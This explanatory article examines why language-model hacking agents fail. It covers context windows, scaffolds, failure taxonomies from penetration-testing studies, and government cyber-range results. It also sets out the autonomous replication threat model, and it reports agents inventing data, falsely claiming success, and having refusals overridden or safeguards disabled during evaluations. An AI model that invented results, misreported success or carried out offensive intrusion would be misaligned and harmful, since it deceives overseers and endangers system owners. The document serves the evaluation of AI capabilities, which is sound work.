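# Why language-model agents have failed at hacking, and how short context windows kept them from recovering

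## How a language-model agent attempts a hacking task

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it choose actions on a computer, such as commands, and read the results. Since 2023, AI companies, universities and government institutes have given such agents hacking goals in controlled settings to learn how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out without a person's help. The first models could carry out very little. Testers saw them make basic errors and, in long attempts, lose track of what they had already found or tried, because they could process only a limited amount of text at once. As early as March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* attributed the newly released model's "significant limitations for cybersecurity operations" to its tendency to hallucinate (state invented things as fact) and its limited context window.

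### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's actions and controls what input it gets next. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple design in detail. The researchers worked at ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities, and built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

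The scaffold first sends the model a prompt that states the goal and lists the kinds of action it can take. The model may write a few lines of reasoning about what to do next before giving an action, often a command, in a fixed format. The scaffold extracts the action, runs it on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and appends the reasoning, action and result to the prompt. This cycle is called a step. The next step starts from the longer prompt, and the run continues until the agent returns an answer or the testers conclude that it never will, for instance because it keeps repeating itself.

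Suppose the goal is to summarise a text file. The model cannot do this in its first step, because the prompt contains the file's name but not its contents. So it writes an action that displays the file. The scaffold runs the action and appends the contents to the prompt, and the model can then write the summary. A hacking task works the same way, except that the useful facts arrive piecemeal over dozens or hundreds of steps, mixed with a lot of output that turns out not to matter.

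The scaffold affects what the agent can do. Three of the four agents in the ARC Evals study could use a web browser and hand a subtask to a subagent, a second instance of the model that starts with an empty history. The simplest agent could only reason and run commands. Kinniment and colleagues therefore cautioned that their results applied to those particular agents, and that others might build more capable ones from the same models.

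### What the model knows during a run

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which average about four characters of English. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The version of GPT-4 in two of the ARC Evals agents had a context window of about 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 128,000 characters. The instructions, the goal, the model's reasoning, and every command and result have to fit in that window.

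The agent's context window fills quickly. If the window holds W tokens, the opening prompt takes up P and each step adds s on average, the window is full after about (W − P) / s steps. A 32,000-token window would fill after 30 steps if the prompt took 2,000 tokens and the average step 1,000 (the prompt and step sizes are only illustrative). In one attempt at a phishing task in the ARC Evals study, the agent took more than a hundred actions, spread over more than a dozen subtasks.

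The scaffold determines what happens when the context window is full. In the simplest ARC Evals agent, the scaffold dropped early actions from the prompt and continued the run. It also put only short outputs into the prompt, so that the window filled more slowly, and saved long ones to a file that the agent could open. A run can thus use many more tokens than the window holds. Testers limit it with a token budget, the total number of tokens that an agent may use in one attempt.

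Losing an early action matters so much because the model's weights don't change during an ordinary run. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns one text into the next. Training sets them, and they hold a good deal of general knowledge, such as how networks are put together or what a common security tool does, but nothing from the run itself. The model computes each step's output from the weights and the current prompt, so at step 60 it can use a password found in step 5 only if the prompt still contains the password or points to a file where the agent saved it. Otherwise the model has no record that it ever found a password, while a person who mislaid a notebook would usually remember that there was a password and roughly where it came from.

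Context forgetting occurs when the agent acts without a fact it found earlier in the run, either because the fact has left the context window or because the model no longer uses it. Text can be in the window and still have no effect on the next action, so a larger window alone does not guarantee that the agent will use what it found.

### Why each phase of an attack depends on earlier findings

A penetration test is a simulated attack meant to find weaknesses in a computer system before a real attacker does. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into phases that professional methods commonly use. The tester first gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), then identifies the services its machines offer and the possible ways in (enumeration). Next, the tester uses a weakness to gain access to a machine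 (exploitation), then obtains higher privileges on it and moves from it to others in the network (post-exploitation).

Each phase uses the results of earlier phases. A tester can list services only on machines that reconnaissance found, and chooses an attack based on the services that enumeration found running. Moving through the network often depends on credentials (names, passwords and keys) found on another machine hours earlier. Deng and colleagues found that agents discovered credentials during reconnaissance but no longer had them when exploitation began, so the agents searched for them again or failed to log in. A scaffold that discards the oldest text first makes this worse, because it removes the results of reconnaissance just as later phases need them.

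Even an attack on a single website can require an agent to use what it found in earlier steps. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) describes a GPT-4 agent that had to work out how a site's database was organised and keep that in its context while it extracted the protected information. In another attack, the agent had to find a file's exact location and use it later when it wrote its code.

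Deng and colleagues describe a penetration test as a broad search over many possible entry points that narrows to a deep search along a promising one. The tester must constantly decide when to give up on a path, which requires a record of what has already failed. In several cases, the GPT-4 agent of 2024 tried one attack, recognised that it had not worked, and went back to try another. So it had some ability to change course, at least on targets as small as one website. It is less clear whether that ability would survive a run too long for the context window.

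### Capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and live systems

Reports that an agent "can hack" or "cannot hack" mean little unless they specify the kind of target. The easiest target to build is a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the player must find a hidden string (the flag) in a deliberately vulnerable system. The player therefore knows that a solution exists. Deng and colleagues note that such tasks have a single attack path by design, whereas a real system may have no exploitable weakness or may require a wide search to find one.

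A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, arranges the machines, services and vulnerabilities in its ranges into a chain that begins where the attacker first gets access to the network. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute started with public capture-the-flag tasks but moved away from them because they lacked realism, were of limited complexity and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI regards these tasks as tests of separate skills, while a real attack strings together dozens of steps across several machines, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. This length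 makes ranges much more useful for studying forgetting than short exercises, where the whole attempt may fit into the model's context window.

Ranges vary a good deal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces a newer one called Zero Energy, an enterprise network that the institute modelled on a reviewed security design without planting a route to success. It still differs considerably from a working company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it lacked, among other things, real users, cloud identity services and a security team to respond to an intrusion.

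A live system has everything that a range leaves out, but its owner would suffer if a test went wrong, so testers tend to reproduce only some of the conditions of a live attack. AISI spent two weeks using models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform, a copy used for trying out changes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, a test suite that sets models to work on real software and hardware. These tests avoid artificial targets, but they don't involve attacking an organisation whose staff are trying to stop the attack.

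### The claim, and why safety researchers cared about it

Early testers attributed the agents' failures to limited skill and limited memory. In their account, the models do not know enough, or do not reason well enough, to carry out the attack. They misread errors, invent results and choose hopeless plans. An agent with a short context window also forgets its failures and the workarounds it adopted after them. It may discover that one tool does not work on a certain machine and that another does, then return to the first tool once those steps have dropped out of the prompt.

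An agent that lacks skill should fail even on a short task with every relevant fact available, whereas an agent limited by memory should complete the individual stages but fail when it has to combine them. Deng and colleagues made a similar distinction when they reviewed the records of 200 failed attempts. They counted a failure as a capability gap if the agent had described the right approach but executed it badly, for example with a malformed command. They counted it as a complexity barrier if the agent failed despite having already used its tools successfully in the same session. Complexity barriers include forgotten credentials, but also committing too early to one line of attack, which is poor planning and can happen even with a perfect record of the run. A short context window therefore doesn't explain every failure on a long task.

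Safety researchers took an interest in all this for a reason that goes beyond computer crime. Kinniment and colleagues were trying to measure what they named autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability, on their definition, to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime committed online;
- turn that income, or anything else it has at its disposal, into additional computing power;
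- set up its weights and scaffold on further machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt a different one.

The definition does not require that the system be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the weights, since the system might then have access to them anyway. They worried that a system past the threshold would be very hard to limit. Anyone assessing it would have to consider what it could achieve with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which could spend their earnings on making more copies or training a more capable successor.

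The fourth condition connects the claim about hacking to this larger concern. An agent does not meet it if it cannot tell that its strategy has failed, however good its individual commands are, or if its failures have dropped out of its context. In 2023 this was somewhat reassuring. Kinniment and colleagues judged their agents, which solved only the easiest of 12 tasks, to be far from autonomous replication. Using such a result to call a system safe is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because tests show that it cannot do the dangerous thing.

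An argument of this kind depends on the tests behind it, and it becomes less reliable as they go out of date. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 before release and found them ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task), and it never tested the released version. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the released model had a longer context and solved problems better, and that both improvements were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations. The context limit had therefore changed before the first results were public. Kinniment and colleagues similarly warned that better scaffolds, fine-tuning or larger models could each produce agents to which their findings no longer applied.

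Much of the claim that language-model agents fail at hacking no longer holds for the strongest models of late 2026. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. But GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges that Irregular ranked as "Elite", the hardest in its September 2026 tests on real software and hardware.

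## Failures of skill, tool use and judgement

An agent can fail at a hacking task even when everything it needs is still in its context window. It may get the syntax of a command wrong, misread the output, or invent a fact that isn't in it. It may also use its tools competently but make bad decisions, such as persisting too long with an approach that can't work, gathering information without ever acting on it, giving up early, or claiming a success it didn't achieve. Testers have recorded all of these failures since 2023, though how often they occur depends heavily on the model and how recent it is.

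### The first agents

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues ran each of their four agents on 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was a phishing attack on a real student who had agreed to take part. Most tasks were not hacking, but they required the same basic work of running commands, interpreting errors and using online services. The agents completed nine of the 48 runs and partly completed three more. All four found the password, two placed a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

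The researchers noted a reason for each failure, and only one of these notes mentions an agent losing track of something it had found. Loops were much more common, appearing in the notes on eight of the 36 runs that failed outright. One agent ended more than half of its uncompleted tasks in a loop. The researchers' setup may be partly responsible. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero to make runs easier to reproduce. At that setting a model picks the most probable continuation, so an agent that has repeated a failed action is likely to repeat it again. Kinniment and colleagues warned that small changes in temperature, fine-tuning or scaffold might affect the looping.

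Agents also often misdiagnosed their errors. They concluded that their credentials were invalid when the real cause was a mistake in their code or missing software, so they tried to fix the wrong thing. Some made up information they could not find. An agent that had to identify a company's new employees invented names and email addresses. Another, which had to count the dogs in a photograph, decided to train its own image-recognition model and invented a dataset to train it on.

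The agents also handled their own situation poorly. When they passed a subtask to a subagent, they often left out the credentials it would need. The Claude agent had to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed where the scaffold was, never checked, and tried to stop it as a test. If the scaffold had been on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down.

The phishing run shows how such errors combine. The GPT-4 agent had to obtain a particular student's Harvard login details. It delegated the background research without mentioning that the student was at Harvard, and the research turned up a different person with the same name. The agent then drafted an invitation tailored to that person. Its copy of the university's login page was so unconvincing that the run could at best have counted as a partial success. When it tried to sign up for web hosting, it gave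 an invented email address, although the testers had provided a working account. A security check stopped it at one provider, and at another it kept clicking the wrong part of the page.

Ten times during this run the model refused to continue, and human overseers replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to go on, in order to measure the agent's ability rather than its willingness. Even with that help, the agent never noticed that it had the wrong person. Its overall plan was reasonable, but it had no habit of checking an early result before building on it.

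### Mistakes that agents did not go back to correct

AISI (2024) found a similar weakness in May 2024, when it tested five unnamed, publicly available models. The most capable models solved more than half of 83 capture-the-flag tasks written for high-school students. On 12 tasks for university students, they could sometimes work out what a compiled program did, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. The models did about as well on ten unpublished tasks, which suggests they had not simply memorised solutions from the internet.

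AISI's analysis of why agents failed comes from a separate set of tasks, mainly in software engineering. Short tasks would take an expert less than an hour, and long ones could take more than four hours, up to 20. The two better models completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. A third model completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and AISI did not try it on the long ones.

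On short tasks, the agents often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they made good initial plans but tested their solutions too little or failed to correct early mistakes. They sometimes invented constraints or treated unfinished subtasks as complete. Each attempt at a long task had a budget of 10 million tokens, so in principle the agents had plenty of room to check their work.

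A syntax error usually does limited damage because the computer reports it. Kinniment and colleagues observed that their agents could recover from some mistakes, especially when the error message was informative. But no error message appears when an agent wrongly believes that a subtask is finished, or that a password belongs to one machine when it belongs to another. Unless the agent thinks to check, everything it does next rests on the mistake. Longer tasks offer more chances for this to happen.

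The 2024 results were soon out of date. AISI later reported that models could complete over 40% of hour-long software tasks, up from under 5% in late 2023, and that in 2025 they began to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

### Giving up and false claims of success

Some runs end well before the agent has used up its budget. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened on 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each vulnerability, the agent received the project's code, with a median length of about 390,000 lines, and a short description of the flaw. It had to produce an input that triggered the flaw and crashed the program. The agent could test an input by submitting it and seeing whether the program crashed.

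Even so, about 30% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenHands, ended because the agent gave up or wrongly declared success. Wang and colleagues count the two together. When the agent also received a crash report and the developers' fix, it succeeded far more often, but 26% of runs still ended in one of these two ways.

In about a fifth of runs, GPT-4.1 also wrote out very long inputs character by character, although a line of code could have generated them. These inputs often exceeded its output limit and produced actions that the scaffold could not interpret. It made about 30 attempts per run to list or search files, and about eight of them failed. This resembles the reconnaissance that testers see in network attacks, where an agent keeps gathering information without deciding how to use it. Wang and colleagues suggest that better search tools would free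 up steps for reasoning.

OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask for the user's confirmation, which ended the run, and it solved only about 2.5% of the tasks. By contrast, nearly half of the runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 continued for 80 to 100 steps, at or near the limit, without success. The model still solved 17.9% of the tasks, the best result for any model without extended reasoning.

Such figures depend a good deal on the test conditions. GPT-5 solved 7.7% of a 300-task sample with minimal reasoning and 22.0% when it could reason at length before acting. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, which had similar success rates but solved different tasks. Together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Some of that gain would come from having four attempts, but a failed run was still often a poor guide to whether the model could do the task.

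By 2025 the newest models gave up much less often. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Two developers released the models between February 2024 and May 2025, and AISI identified them only by letter and number. On a sample of unsolved tasks, three of the earlier models spent 20–60% of their messages claiming the task was impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. One model wrote long, emotional resignation letters. Another got stuck repeating itself, and a third switched back and forth between approaches.

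The newest model from each developer showed almost none of this resignation. These two models also solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models of early 2024. AISI presents the analysis as preliminary. To check for resignation, it used another language model to label messages from a small number of tasks, and it had not fully validated the labels.

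The transcripts also showed that one model refused to take part in at least 30% of its attempts. It entered its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called about 60,000 times over 710 attempts. AISI acknowledged that it could not tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused. Because a success rate counts refusals as failures, a low score does not show inability unless refusals have been ruled out.

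### How the mix of failures changes with the length of an attack

Deng and colleagues published the most detailed classification of these failures in February 2026. They tested five existing hacking agents (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise) with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4). Cochise specialises in the Windows networks that companies use to manage their accounts and computers.

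The researchers used three benchmarks. XBOW has 104 web challenges that typically require one to three stages of attack, and each stage may take an agent several steps. The PentestGPT benchmark has 13 vulnerable machines, and the agent must gain full control of each. GOAD simulates a company's Windows network of five machines, and a successful attack links five to ten stages across several of them.

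Two researchers independently read the 200 failed attempts, 40 from each agent, then settled their disagreements. Deng and colleagues classified 42% of the failures as capability gaps (poor execution) and the other 58% as complexity barriers (poor planning or lost information).

| Failure | Category | Share of the 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | Capability gap | 26% |
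| Misread output or missing knowledge | Capability gap | 16% |
| Context forgetting | Complexity barrier | 18% |
| Committing too early to one path | Complexity barrier | 16% |
| Poor balance between reconnaissance and attack | Complexity barrier | 12% |
| Completed stages that the agent failed to link | Complexity barrier | 12% |

Context forgetting was the main problem in less than a fifth of the failures. Agents that failed to link the stages of an attack had often lost information too, but even if all of those cases count as forgetting, the total is only 30%. The remaining failures came from poor execution or poor choices.

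Poor choices are not always easy to distinguish from poor memory, though. On one difficult machine, PentestGPT obtained the password hashes, then failed 47 times to crack one of them and never considered another way past the login page. This looks like premature commitment, but Deng and colleagues also attribute it to the accumulated history, which had degraded the model's reasoning so much that it did not reconsider what it had found. Across the 13 machines, PentestGPT went an average of 12.4 steps down a path before trying another.

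An agent that gets stuck in reconnaissance makes the opposite mistake, collecting information exhaustively without ever deciding that it has enough to attack. Deng and colleagues attribute both errors to the agent's inability to judge how hard a path will be. If it can't tell whether a path needs three more steps or 30, it has no good basis for continuing or stopping.

The mix of failures changed sharply with the length of the attack. On XBOW, 68% of failures were capability gaps, while on GOAD 79% were complexity barriers. This makes sense, since an agent that needs only one or two stages has little opportunity to plan badly or forget a credential. But length may not explain the whole difference, because attacking a company network also requires different knowledge and tools from attacking a website. The overall split of 42% to 58% also depends on how many attempts the researchers took from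 each benchmark. A sample with more web challenges would have contained more capability gaps.

### Repairing tools and repairing plans

To check their classification, Deng and colleagues tried to fix each type of failure separately. They first gave PentestGPT documentation and instructions for tools it had lacked or used badly. Its completion rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%, as one would expect if many of its failures there came from wrong syntax and missing knowledge. The 27% matches its result with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

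For the planning failures, they had the scaffold estimate the difficulty of each possible path while the attack was under way. The estimate is a weighted sum:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other open paths. E is the strength of the evidence that the path will work, C is the fraction of the context window already in use, and S is the success rate of the agent's actions on this path so far. A higher D means a harder path. Suppose a path has the longest estimated route (H = 1), weak evidence (E = 0.3), a fifth of the window in use (C = 0.2) and one success in five actions (S = 0.2). Its D is 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.71.

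The scaffold directs the agent to gather more information when the score is above 0.6 and to attack when it is below 0.3. Between those scores, the model decides. The scaffold abandons a path whose score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, but can return to it if the agent later finds a credential that might help. The exact weights matter little, since varying them changed the completion rate by no more than about 3%.

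Deng and colleagues report that difficulty estimation cut the rate of complexity barriers from 58% to 27% and left the rate of capability gaps unchanged. Both rates are presumably shares of the same set of attempts, so 31% of those attempts would no longer have failed. They give no table or breakdown by model and benchmark for this result, so it is weaker evidence than their other measurements.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers built up their own agent, PentestGPT v2, one component at a time. All versions used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The basic version solved 54% of the web challenges and took over two of the five machines in GOAD. With better tools, the agent solved 68% of the web challenges but still took over only two machines. Adding planning with difficulty estimates brought the results to 77% and three machines, and adding an external memory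 for findings brought them to 85% and four. Better tools alone therefore didn't help with the long attack on GOAD, whereas planning and memory did, though each gain there was only one machine.

The complete system did best on the web challenges with Claude Opus 4.5, solving 91% in its best trial and 89% on average. The best older agent solved 61%. The complete system took over 12 of the 13 individual machines, compared with nine for the older agents, and four of GOAD's five machines, compared with two. In a live hacking competition between May and August 2025, where no solutions were available, a version using Claude Opus 4.1 solved all eight machines rated easy or medium, two of the three rated hard, and neither of the two in the most difficult category.

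Estimating difficulty can also make an agent give up too soon. PentestGPT v2 never took over one of the 13 machines, which used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the service, but after three failed attempts the scaffold abandoned the path, as designed. Deng and colleagues concede that their difficulty score cannot distinguish a hopeless path from one that needs a new idea, because repeated failure and a lack of evidence produce a high score in both cases.

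### Whether better models make fewer planning errors

Deng and colleagues go further, arguing from these results that the root cause of complexity barriers is "largely invariant to the underlying LLM", meaning that a more capable model would not remove it. In their view, earlier scaffolds mostly compensated for weaknesses that disappear as models improve, such as poor knowledge of tools. They attribute the difficulty of planning over many stages to the nature of penetration testing, so they expect it to remain a problem until someone changes the agent's design.

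Results on the web challenges give good support to part of this argument. The five agents scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so their scores were closer together with the better model. PentestGPT's score rose from 27% to 42%, a larger gain than the tool documentation had produced. Capability gaps thus seem to shrink with a better model as well as with better tools.

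The claim about planning is harder to support because the same older agents also improved on the longer attacks. The table shows the range for the four general-purpose agents and excludes Cochise because it has specialised tools.

| Model | Web challenges solved | Machines taken over, of 13 | GOAD machines taken over, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27–39% | 4–6 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 40–49% | 7–8 | 1 |
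| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 50–61% | 7–9 | 1–2 |

On GOAD, where planning failures dominate, putting a new model in an old scaffold raised the number of machines the agents compromised from none to one or two. This suggests that planning failures depend on the model, but the numbers are small, and some of the improvement may come from better execution of individual stages. The classification of the 200 failures doesn't show whether GPT-5 planned any better than GPT-4o, because it pools attempts with different models.

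The scaffold's difficulty estimates also depend on the model. In a pilot study, GPT-4o's estimates of the number of remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, although it ranked the paths fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect). A model that estimated better would presumably need less help from the scaffold. PentestGPT v2 compromised three GOAD machines with GPT-5.2 in its ordinary mode and four with extended reasoning.

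The experiments establish that planning was a separate bottleneck for the models of late 2025. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 took over at most two GOAD machines when run in the older agents and four when run in PentestGPT v2. A better scaffold helped those models at least as much as moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 had helped the older agents.

Stronger models soon made the broader claim difficult to maintain. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges. AISI has also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. An agent cannot complete such a chain of dependent stages if it regularly commits to the wrong path or never moves on from reconnaissance. These results don't separate the model's contribution from that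 of the scaffold or the token budget, so they don't prove that a better model is enough on its own. Deng and colleagues themselves acknowledge that future models may solve problems they currently classify as hard.

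## What a short context window makes an agent forget

An agent with a short context window loses its earlier history as it works. In two early studies, researchers named lost context more often than any other cause of failure. Agents certainly lose context this way, but it is much harder to show that the loss caused a particular failure, because a model may also ignore text that is still in its prompt.

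### How the window fills

Most of an agent's commands are short, but their output can be very long. A 20-token command may return the source code of a web page or a list of every service on a network.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens. If an agent with that window has an opening prompt of 692 tokens and each step takes 500, it has 7,500 tokens left for its history, enough for 15 steps. To fit step 16, the scaffold drops step 1. After that, the agent loses an old step for every new one, so a password found in step 5 disappears at step 20.

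With the same prompt and step size, larger windows hold far more:

| Context window (tokens) | Room for history (tokens) | Whole steps that fit | Step 1 drops out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 7,500 | 15 | step 16 |
| 128,000 | 127,308 | 254 | step 255 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,308 | 1,998 | step 1,999 |

These figures depend heavily on the size of a step. If steps averaged 5,000 tokens, the 128,000-token window would hold only 25 of them. A single long result can also push out many earlier steps. If step 16 took 4,000 tokens in the smallest window, the scaffold would have to drop steps 1 to 8 at once, more than half of the agent's history.

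If the steps that no longer fit in the context window included a credential, the agent has to find it again or carry on without it. If they included a failed attempt, the prompt no longer shows that it failed, and the model is quite likely to try it again. The repeated attempt then takes up more of the window and pushes out more of the history.

Suppose an agent finds in step 3 that its usual tool fails on the target, and in step 5 that another tool works. The first result drops out of the prompt at step 18 and the second at step 20. If the agent has used the second tool regularly since step 5, the prompt still contains recent examples, and the agent will probably keep using that tool without any record of why. But if it has been doing other work, the prompt no longer contains any trace of either result, and the agent is likely to start with its usual tool again.

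### Dropped history, shortened output and full windows

An agent can also lack a fact because the scaffold shortened a result before the model saw it, and a run can end because the context window fills up. These failures may look alike in a table of results, but they need different fixes.

A scaffold may give a model far less history than its context window can hold. In *CYBENCH*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. At each step, the model received its initial prompt and only the last three steps, up to a limit of 6,000 tokens. An agent that used all 15 of its permitted steps chose its last action without seeing 11 of the previous 14. One of the models, Llama 3.1 405B, has a context window of 128,000 tokens, so the scaffold caused its short memory in these tests.

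When the scaffold shortens a result, the details it cuts never enter the agent's history. *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that divides an attack between separate roles for reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation. If a command returns more than 8,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, a language model extracts the key information and the scaffold passes on only the extract. If the extract omits a detail that later matters, the agent can recover it only by running the command again, and it has no particular reason to do so. A larger window would help only if the scaffold also stopped shortening the output.

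A scaffold that never removes anything avoids both problems, but the run has to stop when the window is full, even though the agent may be on the right path. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an agent using Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an openly available model, more steps on capture-the-flag tasks. Raising the maximum from 10 to 30 steps improved its success rate, though by less and less, and the window limited some of the longer runs, especially when the scaffold had no way to trim the history.

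### GPT-4 with an 8,000-token window

In the summer of 2023, a researcher used a nearly minimal scaffold to test GPT-4 on machines from Hack The Box, a training platform for penetration testers. The researcher read each command before it ran, for safety, but left the decisions to the agent.

The researcher tried GPT-4 on seven machines, all rated easy. It solved two of them at least once, but neither reliably. It may have been close to a third success when the researcher stopped the run by mistake. Solutions to these machines were public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training.

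One of the successful attacks, though small, used 5,200 tokens, nearly two-thirds of the context window. An attack that needed 60% more tokens would not have fit. The researcher found that the window filled up quickly in any substantial session.

The researcher attributed some failures to the model and others to the scaffold. In one kind of model failure, GPT-4 noticed the right vulnerability, attacked it the wrong way, concluded that it was useless and moved on. Scaffold failures were more common at that stage. They included the context window filling up, web pages that the browsing tool could not handle, and programs that waited for input.

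Some failures had both causes. On one machine, GPT-4 had gained access and was looking for the flag when the scaffold returned a partial error. A simple alternative would have worked, but GPT-4 kept trying variations of the same command until it ran out of tokens and the run ended. It would not have run out if it had changed its approach after two or three errors. The researcher ran too few attempts to calculate success rates or measure how often each kind of failure occurred.

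### How often researchers blamed lost context

A larger study from the same year did count the causes of failure. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PENTESTGPT*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard attack 13 vulnerable machines and divided the work into 182 subtasks. The models could not run commands, so human experts carried out their instructions exactly, even when the experts saw an obvious error, and reported the results. GPT-4 completed five machines, Bard two and GPT-3.5 one. All three models were fairly good at some subtasks. For example, each completed nine of the 12 that involved finding a machine's open network ports.

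The researchers then recorded why trials had failed:

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost session context | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Wrong or invented command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan results | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not build a working attack | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

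Lost context was the most common cause of failure for every model. It affected 74 of the 195 trials, or about 38%. The study recorded 285 causes in total, so some trials must have had several, and lost context made up only 26% of them. In many of the 74 trials, the model may have failed for another reason as well.

In 2023, Deng and colleagues attributed the lost context to the fixed window, since a model loses important details when a trial outgrows it. If they are right, a larger window should reduce the problem. The study lists a limit of 8,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 32,000 for GPT-4, yet lost context made up almost the same share of recorded causes of failure for both (23% and 24%). GPT-4 got further on most machines and so had more to remember, which could hide the benefit of a larger window. The study is also inconsistent about GPT-4's window, which it elsewhere gives as 8,000 tokens.

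The researchers also noticed that the models concentrated on whatever the latest messages were about, and rarely turned to another part of the target until they had exhausted the current one. The researchers connected this with earlier findings that language models attend mainly to the beginning and end of a prompt. An agent that ignores the middle of its prompt will behave much like one whose scaffold has deleted that part.

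VulnBot's developers obtained a similar headline figure with much larger windows. Before building their agent, Kong and colleagues ran two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, on basic hacking tasks from a benchmark named AutoPenBench. Both models have windows of 128,000 tokens. Of 220 runs, 203 failed, and the researchers put 86 of those failures (42%) down to lost session context. The breakdown by phase is more informative:

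| Phase in which the run failed | Failures | Attributed to lost context |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 71 | 46 (65%) |
| Scanning | 54 | 9 (17%) |
| Exploitation | 78 | 31 (40%) |

More than half of the cases came from reconnaissance, the first phase, when the models have little history to lose. If lost history were the cause, the problem should be rare at the start and grow as the run goes on. The researchers report that during reconnaissance the models often struggled to understand the user's initial description, a failure of comprehension that a larger context window would not fix.

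The failures during exploitation fit the label better, because the models forgot machines they had already scanned or other results from earlier stages. Without the 46 reconnaissance cases, lost context accounts for 40 of the 203 failures, or about 20%. This is close to the 18% that Deng and colleagues attributed to context forgetting in their 2026 review, though the tasks and models were different.

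Even these runs may not have filled the window. When Kong and colleagues later tested VulnBot on the same benchmark, they limited it to 15 steps. Those steps would have to average more than 8,500 tokens to fill a 128,000-token window. If the earlier runs were about as short, much of the forgotten information was probably still in the prompt.

### Whether a repeated command proves forgetting

A repeated command is the usual sign of forgetting, but an agent may repeat a command for other reasons. To show that forgetting was the cause, a tester would have to check that the earlier result was no longer in the prompt, then restore it and rerun the agent from that point. The PentestGPT and VulnBot studies instead based their counts on the researchers' classification of failed runs.

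Cybench allows at least a partial check, because the scaffold always kept the last three steps. Zhang and colleagues normally had the model write a reflection, a plan, its reasoning and a list of past commands along with each action. They also tested a bare version that wrote only the action, and they give one of its runs as an example of context loss. In that run, the agent wrote a program, ran it, listed the files, read the challenge's code and then read its own program. It then ran the unchanged program again and reread the challenge's code.

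Forgetting could explain why the agent ran the program a second time, because the first run was four steps earlier and had left the prompt. It explains less well why the agent reread the code. The agent had read it only three steps before, so the code should still have been in the prompt, unless the 6,000-token limit had cut part of it. The agent seems to have had no plan for using what it read.

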